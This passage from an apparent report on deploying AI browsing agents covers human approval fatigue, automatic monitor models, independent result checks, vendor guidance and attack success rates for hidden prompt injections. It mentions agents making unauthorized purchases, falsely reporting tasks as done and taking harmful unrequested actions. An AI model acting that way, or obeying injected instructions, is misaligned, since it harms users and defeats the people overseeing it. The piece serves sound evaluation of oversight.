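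These rules have gaps. A keyword filter may miss a button labelled "remove" or one with only a picture of a bin, and a permitted site may still contain hostile text in a review or an email. A narrow agent is also less useful because it can't, for example, compare prices at a shop that isn't on its list. Someone also has to set up and maintain a separate agent for each job.

### Approval and the people who give it

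An agent that asks for approval before paying for, sending or deleting anything can prevent some of the most serious errors, if the user reads the request. Vardanyan warns of "permission overload", in which users get so many requests that they approve them out of habit.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has unusually direct evidence of this from the company's coding agent. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

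An automatic check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked six commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was using the result to justify a change to its product. People may also look more closely at web purchases than at lines of code. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is far too low for a company to count each click on "approve" as a review.

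Asking users for approval less often, but with more information each time, may work better. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of them had probably changed their minds, but the rejections still show that people had engaged with the plans. For a purchase, this suggests that the agent should ask once, just before payment, and show the item, quantity, total price and delivery address. Any approval step still delays the task, because the agent stops until somebody answers.

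### Checking the result and retesting

The best protection against silent errors is a check that does not depend on the agent's own report. As in the office test, a company can use a program to check the result whenever it knows what a correct one must contain. For a hotel booking, the program can look up the reservation and compare the name, dates and price with the request. This makes silent errors visible, and participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues readily identified faults when a test failed in front of them.

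The check covers only what its designer thought to include. A program can confirm that an agent booked a room under $150, but it can't easily determine whether a better room was available. It also needs access to the final state of the website, and building it may take more work than the agent saves on a task that comes up twice a year. If a person does the checking instead, a list of requirements and assumptions will probably help more than a replay of the agent's steps, given the results of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

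Test results also go out of date. OpenAI gave users of ChatGPT Atlas, the browser that failed at Flappy Bird in 2025, about 30 days' notice that it would stop working on 9 August 2026, and moved its browsing features into ChatGPT (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). A company that had tested Atlas for a particular job would have had to start again. Changes to the model, the harness, the approval settings or the website can also make an old result unreliable.

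Repeating 300 runs after every change is expensive, and on a live site the runs may create real orders. A smaller test can reliably detect only large problems. If a change raises the failure rate to 10%, 30 runs have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If it raises the rate from 1% to 3%, the chance is only about 60%. Frequent small tests are therefore useful for catching serious problems, but they don't show that the reliability claim based on the original 300 runs still holds.

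### What the companies advise

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer browsing agents to the public, but their help pages are cautious about them. Google calls its agent experimental and monitoring the most important protection against risk. It warns that the agent may buy something without permission, add the wrong quantity to a basket or confirm that a task is done when it is not. The agent is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends messages or submits forms, and it may hand control back to the user for payment, but the user remains responsible for its mistakes.

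Google also uses automatic protections, including a separate model that, according to Google Cloud, can veto an action that does not fit the user's goal. This model receives only a description of the proposed action, not the web page, which makes it harder for hidden text to influence it. This might also keep it from detecting a wrong price on the page.

Anthropic has made its Chrome extension available on every paid plan and lets Claude act without approval for each step. But its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases, account creation and permanent deletions in every mode. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends starting with simple research or form-filling, and strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data.

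This advice is hard to reconcile with the company's marketing. In the launch announcement, the company promotes access to internal dashboards and suppliers' portals through the user's existing logins, but on its safety page it recommends a browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. A business that strictly followed the safety page would have to rule out many of the uses in the announcement.

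OpenAI's cloud browser asks for permission before using each website by default and asks separately before consequential actions, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. The reviewer had mixed results and could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. OpenAI tells users to examine links and confirmation details. It also warns that the last screenshot may be blank even when the task has succeeded, so users should check the result before trying again. Someone who retried an order without checking could easily buy the item twice.

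### The case for deploying widely now

Supporters of wide deployment can point out that much of the work people do in a browser is low-risk. If a silent error costs $10, the agent in the example gains more than $3 per task even though it is wrong 5% of the time and nobody checks its work. Waiting for near-perfect reliability would give up that gain on every task. The best agents can already complete ordinary office work for less than a dollar, and a program can check many of the results.

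People also make mistakes, so the fair comparison for an agent is with how the work is done today. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring a person to approve every action was much less effective than an automatic check. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two groups may have been doing different work, but it also favors the automatic check.

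Safety has improved along with ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions, in realistic browsing tests. With all of Anthropic's safeguards running, attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against Claude Opus 5. Developers replace their models every few months, so by the time a model has a long record of reliability, companies may no longer be able to buy it.

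### The case for waiting

Opponents can reply that the calculation depends on how often an agent fails at an organization's own tasks, which few organizations know, and that even fewer know how many of those failures are silent. Organizations won't necessarily learn this from early use, since silent errors produce no report. A company could run an agent for months, see few complaints and conclude that it works, while wrong prices and missing orders accumulate in its records.

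Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If one task in 1,000 causes $10,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10 per task, yet a test of 300 runs would miss the problem about three times in four. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without such a failure. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason. They cite American aviation rules, which aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent running errands on a shopping site doesn't need to be that reliable, but one with access to a bank account needs to be much more reliable than any browsing benchmark can currently show.

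The security results may also be less durable than they look. With the safeguards of November 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time in Anthropic's original test. When the company later used stronger attacks from professional testers, the rate with the best safeguards of that period was 16.7%. The tests differ in other ways, but a low rate against known attacks evidently gives little assurance about new ones. Anthropic describes the problem as a moving target. Under the companies' terms, the user is responsible when an attack succeeds, and the people harmed may include customers who never chose to use an agent.

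The case for deploying an agent is strongest for low-stakes, reversible tasks with an independent check, and weakest for tasks that involve money, private data or other people's accounts. For tasks in between, an organization can let the agent prepare each task and have a person complete the final step, which provides evidence at less risk. This saves less time than full deployment, and the person has to compare the agent's version with an independent answer, or the trial will miss silent errors. Large users can also collect the evidence faster. A company that handles 100 similar bookings a day could collect 300 runs in three days, while someone who makes two a week would need almost three years.
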